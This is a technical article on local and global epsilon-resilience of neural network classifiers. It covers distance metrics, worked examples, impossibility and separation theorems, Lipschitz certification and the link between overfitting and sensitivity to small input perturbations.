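# Local and global ε-resilience of neural networks

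## What local and global ε-resilience mean

An artificial neural network is locally ε-resilient at an input if every input less than a distance ε away gets the same or a similar output. It is globally ε-resilient if this holds at every possible input. Most papers call the property robustness. The phrase "ε-resilient" comes from *Safe AI* (2022), an outline of safety engineering for AI systems by Harald Rueß of the Munich research institute fortiss and Simon Burton of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems. They wanted a requirement that engineers could place on a network in addition to its training data.

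### Networks, classifiers and distances

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the prescribed outputs. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network is a deterministic function f, which always gives the same output for the same input. A classifier is a network that computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score.

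Rueß and Burton use automated emergency braking as their running example. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a version in which a network detects and classifies objects in images from a front-facing camera, and a controller uses the network's output to set steering and throttle. Suppose the network has only two classes, "obstacle" and "clear", and an image consists of a million grey pixels, each a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An image is then a point x in a million-dimensional space. Sensor noise or a slightly longer exposure moves it to a nearby point x', and the engineer needs to know whether the car would still brake.

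"Nearby" has no meaning until someone chooses a metric, a rule d(x, x') that gives the distance between two inputs. A metric is zero only for identical inputs, is the same in both directions, and never makes a detour through a third point shorter than the direct way. Three metrics dominate the literature, and each comes from a norm, a measure of the size of the difference x − x':

- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes of all coordinates.
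- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change in any one coordinate.

The size of a perturbation can depend heavily on the metric, so a value of ε is meaningful only when its metric is given. Brightening every pixel of a dim million-pixel image by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ2 and 10,000 in ℓ1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in all three. The single-pixel change is therefore 100 times larger than the brightening in ℓ∞, but 10,000 times smaller in ℓ1.

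The choice of distance measure matters for the best-known demonstrations of sensitivity. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard image in which turning one pixel green changes the classification of a traffic light from red to green. Rueß and Burton also point to one-pixel attacks. These attacks alter only one pixel, but the change can be as large as ℓ∞ permits, so a network could be 0.1-resilient in ℓ∞ at that image and still misclassify it after a one-pixel change. Shifts and rotations, by contrast, can change many pixel values while the scene looks the same to a driver. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, concede that bounds on perturbations do not generally cover scaling or rotation, and Seshia and colleagues propose "semantic robustness", which measures distance between scenes instead of between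 pixel arrays.

### The definition in symbols

Let X be the set of all possible inputs. In the definition of Rueß and Burton, a network f is locally ε-resilient at x if

for every x' in X with d(x, x') < ε: f(x') = f(x), or alternatively f(x') ≈ f(x).

A network is globally ε-resilient if the condition for local ε-resilience holds for every x in X. The definitions specify neither the metric nor how close two outputs must be to count as similar.

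The inequality is strict, so the condition does not apply to inputs at a distance of exactly ε. Many other papers use d(x, x') ≤ ε, including *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). The choice makes little practical difference, since resilience with "<" at some ε implies resilience with "≤" at every smaller one. The strict version is slightly more convenient because, if some perturbation changes the predicted class, there is a largest ε for which the network is resilient at x, called the resilience radius. An input exactly on the border between two classes has a resilience radius of zero.

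More depends on the choice between "equal" and "similar". For a classifier the natural thing to hold equal is the predicted class, and this strict form is label resilience. The raw scores will nearly always move a little when the input does, so for them one needs a tolerance δ:

for every x' in X with d(x, x') < ε: ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

In output-similarity resilience, ε bounds the change in the input and δ the change in the output. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, call this standard robustness, and call the class-based form classification robustness. They also define a stricter condition, Lipschitz robustness, which requires the output change to be at most L times the input change. A network that meets this condition for input changes up to ε also has output-similarity resilience with δ = Lε. The converse is false, because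 a fixed δ allows the output to jump by δ between two almost identical inputs.

Neither label resilience nor output-similarity resilience implies the other. The scores can change a lot while the same class stays highest, and when two classes are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can swap them. Casadio and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constraint on small images of clothing, then checked the test images with a verification program. All of the images met the output-similarity condition, but only 34% kept the correct class throughout their neighbourhood. For traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. Some of the gap comes from images that the network misclassified before any perturbation, because the label test counts these as failures too.

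Which form an engineer should ask for depends on how the output is used. If a car brakes when the network outputs the label "obstacle", that label has to be stable. For networks that send a number to a controller, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not lead to drastically different control actions. Casadio and colleagues also object to the label form itself, because some images are ambiguous and a small change to those should ideally alter the class.

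The last choice is whether resilience must hold around one input or across all of them. A local result covers only a neighbourhood of one image, so an assessment based on local results depends on which images are tested. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues illustrate this in *Beyond Robustness* with a small decision tree, a simpler kind of classifier, and two slightly different test sets of ten points each. The tree classifies nine points correctly in both sets, but it is both correct and stable on seven points in one set and only four in the other. Global resilience removes this dependence on the test points, but it requires a single ε that works for every input, so the set of inputs must be specified. Fukuda and colleagues use a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and require that a given output differ by at most δ between any two inputs in the box that are at most ε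 apart in ℓ∞. For a road camera, such a box includes static and many other images that the camera would never record. The label form is even harder to satisfy over a whole input space. According to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), the only functions with more than one class that satisfy it are very artificial.

### Outputs compared with each other, not with the truth

The definition does not include the true class of x. If the network calls an empty road an obstacle, and calls every image within ε of it an obstacle too, it is locally ε-resilient at that image. Brau and colleagues similarly note that where a model is confidently wrong, a proof of stability guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Even a braking system that answers "clear" to every image is globally ε-resilient for every ε. For this reason, Calzavara and colleagues reserve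 "stability" for unchanged predictions and "robustness" for predictions that are both unchanged and correct.

Other definitions do bring the truth in. Write c(x) for the true class of x. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three conditions under which a perturbed input x' counts as a failure:

- prediction change: f(x') ≠ f(x)
- corrupted instance: f(x') ≠ c(x)
- error region: f(x') ≠ c(x')

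A network has label resilience at x if its prediction doesn't change within ε of x. All three conditions agree when the network is right about x and the perturbation is too slight to change what the image really shows, which is the usual case in experiments with barely visible noise. They can differ when the network is already wrong about x, or when the perturbation carries x across a true class boundary, for example by erasing a distant pedestrian from the image. The error-region condition is arguably the one a safety engineer cares about, but it usually can't be measured because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, true labels for the perturbed points are usually unavailable.

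Some definitions compare the network's output with the true label and others with the network's own label, and a single paper may use both. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness against the true label, but define their "maximal safe radius", another name for the resilience radius, against the network's own label. Casadio and colleagues argue for using the network's own output. A training penalty based on the true label penalizes a network that is stable but wrong, so it mixes accuracy with resilience. Keeping the two separate means that evidence of resilience never replaces evidence of accuracy. Brau and colleagues combine them in a single measure, robust accuracy, which is the probability that the network classifies an input correctly and is also ε-resilient there.

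### A worked example

A network small enough to check by hand shows most of this. It borrows two ReLU units from a teaching example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang and adds their outputs:

z = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so X is the unit square. The network outputs "obstacle" when z is at least 1 and "clear" otherwise.

On this square x1 + x2 is never negative, and the formula simplifies to z = x1 + max(x1, x2). The border between the classes is the line z = 1. It runs straight up from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and from there diagonally to the corner (0, 1). Everything to the right of it and above it is "obstacle".

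At (0.8, 0.8) the output is z = 1.6, so the network classifies the input as an obstacle with some margin. The resilience radius is the distance to the border, and in all three metrics (0.5, 0.5) is a nearest border point, 0.3 away in each coordinate. That makes the radius 0.3 in ℓ∞, √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 in ℓ2 and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ distance between two points is never more than the ℓ2 distance, which is never more than the ℓ1 distance, so the radii follow this order for any network and any input. A supplier can therefore report a larger radius by using ℓ1, without improving the network.

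The input (0.2, 0.2) shows the effect of the strict inequality. It has z = 0.4, so the output is "clear", and its ℓ∞ distance to the border is again 0.3. Every input closer than 0.3 is also "clear", so the network is locally 0.3-resilient there. The input (0.5, 0.5) is exactly 0.3 away and has z = 1, so its output is "obstacle". If the definition used "≤", every positive ε below 0.3 would work but 0.3 would not, so there would be no largest ε.

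The network classifies (0.5, 0.5) as "obstacle" but (0.499, 0.499), where z = 0.998, as "clear". For every ε > 0, some input within ε of (0.5, 0.5) gets the other class. Label resilience therefore fails at this point, so the network is not globally ε-resilient in the label form for any ε.

The output z is much more stable. If neither coordinate changes by more than t, then x1 and max(x1, x2) each change by at most t, so z changes by at most 2t. This holds everywhere on the square, including at (0.5, 0.5). The network therefore has global output-similarity resilience in ℓ∞ with δ = 2ε, so inputs less than 0.05 apart always give values of z less than 0.1 apart. The factor 2 is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change.

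That constant also gives a distance within which the label cannot change. At (0.8, 0.8) the output is 0.6 above the threshold and falls by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so the label cannot change within a distance of 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, which here is the exact radius. The factor 2 is also valid for ℓ2, but there the division gives 0.3 when the true radius is about 0.42. In general, the method gives a safe underestimate of the radius.

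### Where the definition comes from, and its names

Rueß and Burton cite two works for their definition. One is the 2017 paper by Cheng and colleagues, which Rueß co-authored. It supplies the word "resilience", the strict inequality and the idea of a property of the whole network, with the weights held fixed. Cheng and colleagues measured perturbations in ℓ1 and remarked that other norms may be used, depending on the application. Their measure is the largest perturbation bound that holds for all inputs the network classifies with enough confidence. They point out that without the confidence condition, an input with equal probabilities for all classes can reduce the bound to zero, as happens at (0.5, 0.5) above. Rueß and Burton's shorter wording omits this condition.

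The other work, a 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues, gives several formulations. The optimisation form is to find, for a fixed input x, the smallest perturbation r such that f(x + r) lands in a target set, for example every class except the correct one. The decision form is to determine, for a fixed bound ε, whether any perturbation smaller than ε reaches the target set; the network is robust at x if none does. Requiring robustness at every x gives a global form. If the target set is every class other than f(x), the optimisation form computes the resilience radius and the decision form is local label resilience.

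Seshia and colleagues also give an all-pairs form, with no target set, in which any two inputs less than ε apart must have similar outputs. It has the same logical form as Rueß and Burton's global definition, since "every x, and every x' near it" covers exactly the pairs of nearby inputs. Checking the global property takes more computation than checking the local one because a verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once, with neither input known in advance. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) attributes the poor scalability of earlier methods to this requirement.

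Other papers use these terms inconsistently. Rueß himself switched words within weeks. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022), he writes that networks are usually not "robust", because small changes to the input might cause unexpected behaviour, and again mentions one-pixel attacks. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 400 papers in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* and found no agreed definition of global robustness. Some authors bound the difference between the outputs for any two nearby inputs. Leino and colleagues add an extra answer, in effect "no prediction", which the classifier can use in a strip between the classes. Others take statistics of the local radii over a set of test inputs and call the result global. A network can have one of these properties without the others. Some papers, including Wang and colleagues',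 also swap the letters, using δ for the input and ε for the output.

"Resilience" also has competing meanings. In *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks*, Raghavan, Li and Thomson (2020) use it for a network that keeps its performance after damage to its own components, rather than under perturbed inputs. Calzavara and colleagues call a classifier resilient at x if it is correct at x and stable both at x and at every input in a neighbourhood of x. This condition is stronger than local ε-resilience but weaker than global ε-resilience. According to Wang and colleagues, an ISO/IEC technical report treats resilience as one part of robustness, while a review of machine-learning testing by Zhang and colleagues equates the two.

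### Two claims attached to the definition

Rueß and Burton make two empirical claims alongside the definition. The first is that many networks tend to overfit unless training includes precautions, and that "consequently" relatively small perturbations can often alter the output. Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training data that do not hold for new data. The work they cite is about one-pixel attacks, so it supports the claim about sensitivity much more than the claim about its cause. Cheng and colleagues had earlier suggested a link between the two. They called large perturbation bounds "intuitively inversely related" to overfitting in their introduction and said in their conclusion that the exact relationship deserved a closer look.

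The second claim is that establishing strong resilience properties considerably reduces uncertainty about a network's input-output behaviour. Since the network is deterministic, this uncertainty is an engineer's lack of knowledge about the outputs for untested inputs. In the worked example, one evaluation at (0.8, 0.8) and the ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 determine the answer for a quarter of the unit square. Whether resilience reduces uncertainty comparably for inputs with a million pixels is an empirical question, and Rueß and Burton accept that some uncertainty about outcomes remains. They describe their text as a "thought outline" and say that many of its claims "need further substantiation or disproval".

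## What can be proved about resilience over a whole input space

A network that distinguishes obstacles from clear road cannot be globally ε-resilient in the strict label sense for any useful ε. The proof assumes nothing about layers, weights or training, so better training cannot remove this limit. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker definitions of global resilience, which a network with several classes can satisfy.

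### The strict form allows only one class

Suppose that a classifier f has label resilience at every input for some ε > 0, and that the input space is a box in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1. Take any two inputs x and y, and divide the straight line between them into n equal steps, with n so large that each step is shorter than ε:

x = p0, p1, p2, …, pn = y, where d(pk, pk+1) = d(x, y)/n < ε.

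Suppose f is ε-resilient at every input in the box. Any two inputs x and y can be joined by a chain of points in the box, p0 = x, p1, p2, and so on to y, with each point within ε of the one before. Because f is ε-resilient at p0, p1 has the same label as p0, and the same argument applies at each step until y. So f(x) = f(y) for any x and y, which means f gives the whole box a single label. No two inputs in the box are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞, so with ε = 0.01 a chain of 101 steps is always enough.

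The argument works on every connected space, even one without straight lines between its points. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty parts, each containing a small neighbourhood of every one of its points. An input is reachable if some chain of steps, each shorter than ε, leads to it from x. Any input closer than ε to a reachable input is also reachable, so any input closer than ε to an unreachable input is unreachable. If unreachable inputs existed, the reachable and unreachable inputs would split the space into two such parts, so every input in a connected space must be reachable.

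The result is well known in the verification literature, usually as a remark about borders between classes. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, observe that any model that is not "entirely degenerate" has inputs arbitrarily close to such a border. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, state that the requirement forces the same output for all inputs. The chain argument also works when the input space has gaps, as long as steps shorter than ε can cross them.

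Wider gaps between inputs help because the label can change across them. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) discusses earlier methods that treat two inputs as far apart whenever they differ in a categorical feature. The label can then change between categories, but within a category it cannot depend on any continuous input, so these methods are no use for camera images.

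### Digital images do not escape

An 8-bit camera records only 256 grey levels per pixel, 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1. The set of such images consists of isolated points, so it is not connected. In ℓ∞ there are two cases:

- If ε is greater than 1/255, move every pixel one level at a time towards its value in the target image. Each step has length 1/255, which is less than ε, and at most 255 steps lead from any image to any other. The classifier is constant.
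- If ε is 1/255 or less, no other image lies closer than ε, because two different images differ by at least one level in some pixel. Every classifier then has the property, including one that assigns labels at random.

The threshold is the same in ℓ1 and ℓ2. In these norms, each step of the chain changes one pixel by one level, so a million-pixel image may need 255 million steps. No value of ε makes global ε-resilience both informative and compatible with two classes.

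Rueß and Burton allow outputs to be "equal" or "similar". A classifier with more than one class cannot meet the "equal" requirement everywhere, because of inputs less than ε from a border between classes. An engineer can therefore require global resilience only with similar outputs, or with exceptions. The following repairs differ in how they treat the inputs near a border.

### Bounding the change in the scores

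Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, compare scores instead of labels. Write s_i(x) for the score that the network gives class i. In a region D of inputs, they require that

for all x, x' in D with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε, and for every class i: |s_i(x) − s_i(x')| < δ.

This is output-similarity resilience, applied to each class separately. The output no longer has to stay constant along a chain of steps, because a score can change by almost nδ over n steps. The label can change at a border, but the network cannot go from clearly favoring one class to clearly favoring another within a short distance. For example, let ε be 0.01 and δ be 0.1, with scores that behave like probabilities. Lowering the "obstacle" score from 0.95 to 0.05 is a change of 0.9, which needs at least ten steps, so the two images must be more than 0.09 apart.

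A single statement of this kind covers infinitely many inputs, including those on borders. It also implies some label resilience. Within a distance ε, the highest score falls by less than δ and every other score rises by less than δ, so the label stays the same if the highest score leads every other by at least 2δ. With two classes whose scores add up to 1, and δ = 0.1, this holds for every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.6.

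The drawback is that inputs with nearly tied scores get no guarantee about their label. δ is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, because dividing all scores by 1,000 divides the smallest possible δ by 1,000 without changing any label.

Katz and colleagues considered the global form too hard to check at the time and recommended applying the same bound around single inputs. They tried this on a network for aircraft collision avoidance at five arbitrarily chosen inputs, with ε = 0.018. Three inputs satisfied the bound with δ = 0.01, four with δ = 0.02 and all five with δ = 0.03, so whether the network passed depended on the chosen tolerance. The global form is still in use, and Fukuda and colleagues adopted it in 2026.

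### Exempting predictions with low confidence

Labels can also stay in the definition if it ignores predictions that the network makes with little confidence. Cheng and colleagues already had a condition of this sort in 2017. Athavale and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the value e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^(s_k) over all classes k. The largest of these values is the confidence, conf(x). For a threshold κ, their definition is

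for all x, x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ: f(x) = f(x').

Only x has to be confident, so the definition is asymmetric. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* introduces a symmetric form, which applies only if both predictions are confident:

for all x, x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε, conf(x) > κ and conf(x') > κ: f(x) = f(x').

The constant-classifier proof now fails because the label can switch where confidence is low. Along a chain from a confident "obstacle" to a confident "clear", the scores change continuously, so the two highest are equal somewhere on the way. Two equal probabilities are at most 0.5 each, so with κ above 0.5 the chain passes through a zone of low confidence, where neither definition requires successive labels to agree.

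Every softmax classifier has such a zone around its borders, but it may be extremely thin, and the definitions require a minimum width. Under the symmetric form, confident inputs of different classes must be more than ε apart. Under the asymmetric form, they must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

The paper on differential zonotopes gives an example of a network that takes a single number x as input and outputs the scores x and 0. The network chooses class A if x is at least 0 and class B otherwise. Its confidence reaches 0.75 at x = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for class A and at x ≈ −1.10 for class B. With κ = 0.75, inputs confidently assigned to different classes are therefore at least about 2.2 apart, so the network satisfies the symmetric form for ε = 1.5. It fails the asymmetric form for the same ε, because the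 input 1.1 is confidently A while −0.4, which is 1.5 away, is B with a confidence of about 0.6. The asymmetric form holds only up to ε ≈ 1.10.

The appropriate form depends on how the system handles uncertain predictions. If it passes them to a person or discards them, a perturbation that leads to an uncertain wrong answer may be tolerable, and the symmetric form is enough. If the system acts on the label whatever its confidence, it needs the asymmetric form, which is harder to prove. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values, *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* reports a proof of the symmetric form at ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.9, but the attempt to prove the asymmetric form timed out.

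Neither form limits how much of the input space the network may be uncertain about. In the example, dividing both scores by ten pushes the confident regions out to x ≈ ±11 and raises the largest ε for the symmetric form from 2.2 to 22, although every input keeps its label. A network that is never confident satisfies both forms for every ε. A claim of confidence-based resilience therefore needs to include the share of realistic inputs on which the network is confident.

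### Letting the network abstain

Leino and colleagues give the classifier an additional output, written ⊥, which means that it declines to choose a class. Their definition of global resilience is

for all x, x' with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε: f(x) = f(x'), or f(x) = ⊥, or f(x') = ⊥.

Regions with different classes must then be more than ε apart, with a strip of abstentions between them. Treating every low-confidence prediction as ⊥ makes this the same condition as the symmetric form above. Leino and colleagues add a way to build networks that satisfy it by construction.

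The construction extends the Lipschitz calculation from the worked example to several classes. Let K_i be the Lipschitz constant of the score of class i, or an upper bound on it. Suppose the network chooses class j at x. At a distance t from x, the score of j is at least s_j(x) − K_j·t, and the score of any rival i is at most s_i(x) + K_i·t. Class j stays ahead of i as long as

t < (s_j(x) − s_i(x)) / (K_i + K_j).

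The smallest of these quotients over all rivals is a certified radius, a distance within which the label provably stays the same.

If two classes have scores of 3.0 and 1.5, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 2, the certified radius is (3.0 − 1.5)/(2 + 2) = 0.375. At that distance, the leading score could fall by 0.75 and the other could rise by 0.75, making both 2.25. To decide whether to abstain, the network computes a score for ⊥ equal to the other class's score plus (K_i + K_j)·ε. For ε = 0.3, this is 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7, which is below 3.0, so the network outputs the leading class. For ε = 0.4, it is 3.1, so the network abstains.

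A network that performs this test with ε/2 is globally resilient for distance ε. If it answers at two inputs no more than ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The certificate at each input guarantees that the halfway point has the same label as that input, so the two inputs have the same label.

The sum K_i + K_j allows for the worst case, in which one score falls and the other rises, each as steeply as it can. Brau and colleagues give a bound for networks with a known Lipschitz constant L for the whole list of scores. In ℓ2, the radius is then the lead of the winning score divided by √2·L. With L = 2, the example's radius grows from 0.375 to about 0.53. They also point out that only the scores can have a Lipschitz constant, because the label of a classifier with more than one class jumps at a border.

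A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a network more resilient. *LiST* (2026) notes that dividing the scores by a number divides the constant by the same number. The radius therefore stays the same. For example, scores of 0.30 and 0.15 with constants of 0.2 again give a radius of 0.375. To enlarge the radius, training has to increase the top score's lead relative to the constant.

The Lipschitz constant is also hard to compute. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large networks. The usual substitute is an upper bound, the product of the layers' constants. In ℓ2, the constant of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of a ReLU layer is 1. In the two-unit network from the worked example, both weight matrices have the constant √2, and the product, 2, happens to be exact. In deep networks the product is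 often far too large. Leino and colleagues obtained a bound of about 12 million for a conventionally trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With that bound, a lead of 1.5 would certify a radius of about a ten-millionth at best.

Their own networks include the certificate in training. The correct answer in the training data is never ⊥, so the training procedure penalises a network for each example on which it abstains, and this keeps the constants down. The bound for CIFAR-10 fell to 15.8. A search for the steepest change in the scores reached 11.0, so the true constant lies between these two values. The accuracy on test images, with all distances in ℓ2, was as follows:

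| Images | ε | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs) | 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

The conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network classified 85.7% of the images correctly, so the guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy by almost nine percentage points. The guarantee is also modest, because an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 allows only changes such as shifting 1,296 of an image's 3,072 colour values by one level each, or one value by 36 levels.

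*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) improves on these results with larger networks whose weight matrices leave all distances unchanged. Each layer with such a matrix has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants does not grow with depth. The networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million. They raise certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by up to eight percentage points at ε = 1.

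A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show that earlier implementations could wrongly certify inputs in some circumstances. One cause is power iteration, a common way to approximate the Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix, which does not guarantee an upper bound. An estimate that is too low makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier and proved its code correct.

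### Requiring resilience only where data lie

The definitions so far cover the whole input space, but one can instead require label resilience only at realistic inputs. If these inputs form well-separated groups, one for each class, the chain from one class to another must cross a gap where this requirement does not apply.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove that if any two realistic inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every realistic input and on every point closer than r to one. For each class i, let g_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest g_i. At a member of class j, g_j is 0 and every other g_i is at least 2. Moving by less than r changes each of these values by less than 1, so g_j stays below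 1, the others stay above 1, and the classifier still chooses j.

They then measured the separation in four image datasets. The distances in the table are in ℓ∞, and ε is the perturbation size that experiments on each dataset typically use.

| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
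| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The theorem requires a distance of at least 2ε, and every dataset has at least 3ε, though two of them only after cleaning. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. No classifier can classify two identical images correctly if their labels differ, but such cases were rare.

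Earlier papers had suggested that accuracy and resilience inevitably conflict. These measurements are good evidence that the images in these four collections do not cause such a conflict at the usual values of ε. They are weaker evidence about images in general, because a finite sample contains only some of the possible inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that classes might be closer together in unlimited data, but argue that close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none.

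Curated collections may also be unusually easy in this respect, because they consist mostly of clear examples, while a road camera also records ambiguous ones. For example, as a pedestrian gradually disappears in thickening fog, each image differs only slightly from the one before, and at some point the correct label changes from "obstacle" to "clear". If the realistic inputs include every stage of this sequence, small steps connect the two classes, and the constant-classifier argument applies to these inputs as well. An engineer would have to leave the ambiguous images out of the requirement or allow the network to abstain on them.

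The separation theorem also offers no practical way to obtain the classifier, because its formula uses the distance to every possible member of a class, and nobody has a complete list of realistic images. Leino and colleagues prove a related result for finite sets of points. If a classifier's local slopes are small enough to certify such a set, some other classifier gives the points the same labels and certifies them with one constant for the whole space. They add that training may not easily find such a network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also locates the difficulty in learning resilient classifiers that work on new data, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

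### What remains to be checked for a given network

The constant-classifier argument shows that no useful classifier can have one property, and the separation theorem shows that some function has a weaker one. Neither determines whether a particular trained network is resilient. The separation theorem implies that a resilient and accurate classifier exists for the CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues measured. But the accuracy of Leino and colleagues' conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 85.7% to 31.9% when they attacked it with perturbations of at most 36/255 in ℓ2.

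The Lipschitz certificate applies to a given network, but it can only prove resilience, not disprove it. If the certified radius is at least ε, the network is ε-resilient at that input. If the radius is smaller, the result is inconclusive, because the network may lack resilience or the bound on its Lipschitz constant may be too loose. An exact answer requires a computation with the network's actual weights. This is difficult because, as Katz and colleagues explain, each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n such units can require up to 2^n separate cases.

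## Theorems that link overfitting to sensitivity

Rueß and Burton gave no argument for their claim that overfitting makes networks sensitive. Cheng and colleagues linked the two on the grounds that tolerating a perturbation can be viewed as generalising from the training examples. Several theorems, most of which concern training data with wrong labels, describe when the link holds. Whether it does depends on the number of examples, input dimensions and weights in the network.

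### Three meanings of overfitting

"Overfitting" usually means a gap between training error and test error. Cheng and colleagues use the word roughly this way, to mean poor generalisation to new inputs. This gap is a poor measure of resilience, because both errors are averages over unperturbed inputs. A network can classify 99% of the training images and 99% of the test images correctly, and still change its output when almost any of them is perturbed very slightly.

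Overfitting can also mean interpolating wrong labels. Large training sets usually contain some, and a network that fits every example exactly has to reproduce them.

In a third usage, overfitting means a loss of resilience late in training, when the network tolerates smaller and smaller perturbations of test inputs while its training error continues to fall. Under this definition, the claim that overfitting explains sensitivity is circular, because the two are the same thing. The observation that resilience falls late in training is still useful in practice. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) suggests stopping training once the error has fallen to the level of the noise in the labels, and cites supporting experiments by Rice and colleagues.

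The theorems mostly deal with overfitting in the sense of interpolating wrong labels. Rueß and Burton's outline treats the training examples as a specification, so a network counts as incorrect if its outputs differ from the training labels. If some of those labels are wrong, a network can be "correct" in this sense only by overfitting.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) constructs rules that fit every noisy label and still approach the best possible test error. This disproved statisticians' long-held assumption that interpolating noisy data ruins accuracy on new data. One rule averages the labels of the nearest training examples, with weights that grow without limit as the distance shrinks. At a training input, that example's own label outweighs all the others, but a short distance away the prediction reflects the average of the nearby labels. This combination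 of a perfect fit to noisy data and good predictions on new data is usually called benign overfitting (*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, 2026). Although the overfitting does little harm to the average error, outputs close to a wrong label can still be wrong.

### A nearest-neighbour example

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the correct label is "clear" everywhere. Someone labels n randomly drawn training inputs and mistakenly marks each one "obstacle" with probability η = 0.01. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training example. It interpolates the training data because each training input is its own closest example.

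Each wrong example determines the output on the stretch of the interval that is nearest to it, which is about 1/n long. There are about n/100 wrong examples, so the wrong stretches cover about 1% of the interval however large n is. The ordinary error therefore stays near 1%. (If the test labels contain the same rate of mistakes, the measured error is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 2%.)

The number of inputs close to a wrong example behaves differently. For an input x, the chance that a given training example is both within 0.01 of x and wrong is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Apart from small effects at the ends of the interval, the share of inputs within 0.01 of at least one wrong example is

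1 − (1 − 0.0002)^n.

| Training examples | Wrong examples | Average length of a wrong stretch | Ordinary error | Inputs within 0.01 of a wrong example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 1% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 1% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 1% | more than 99.99% |

With 1,000 examples or more, almost none of the inputs in the last column are locally 0.01-resilient. Most of them get the output "clear" but are less than 0.01 away from an input that gets "obstacle". More data makes the wrong stretches shorter but more numerous, and accuracy on randomly chosen inputs would be 99% every time.

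The last column would be the same for any classifier that reproduces the wrong labels, not only the nearest-neighbour rule, because any such classifier outputs "obstacle" at those points. A majority vote among the nearest 15 examples does not interpolate, and it would almost never output "obstacle" there because at least eight of the 15 labels would have to be wrong.

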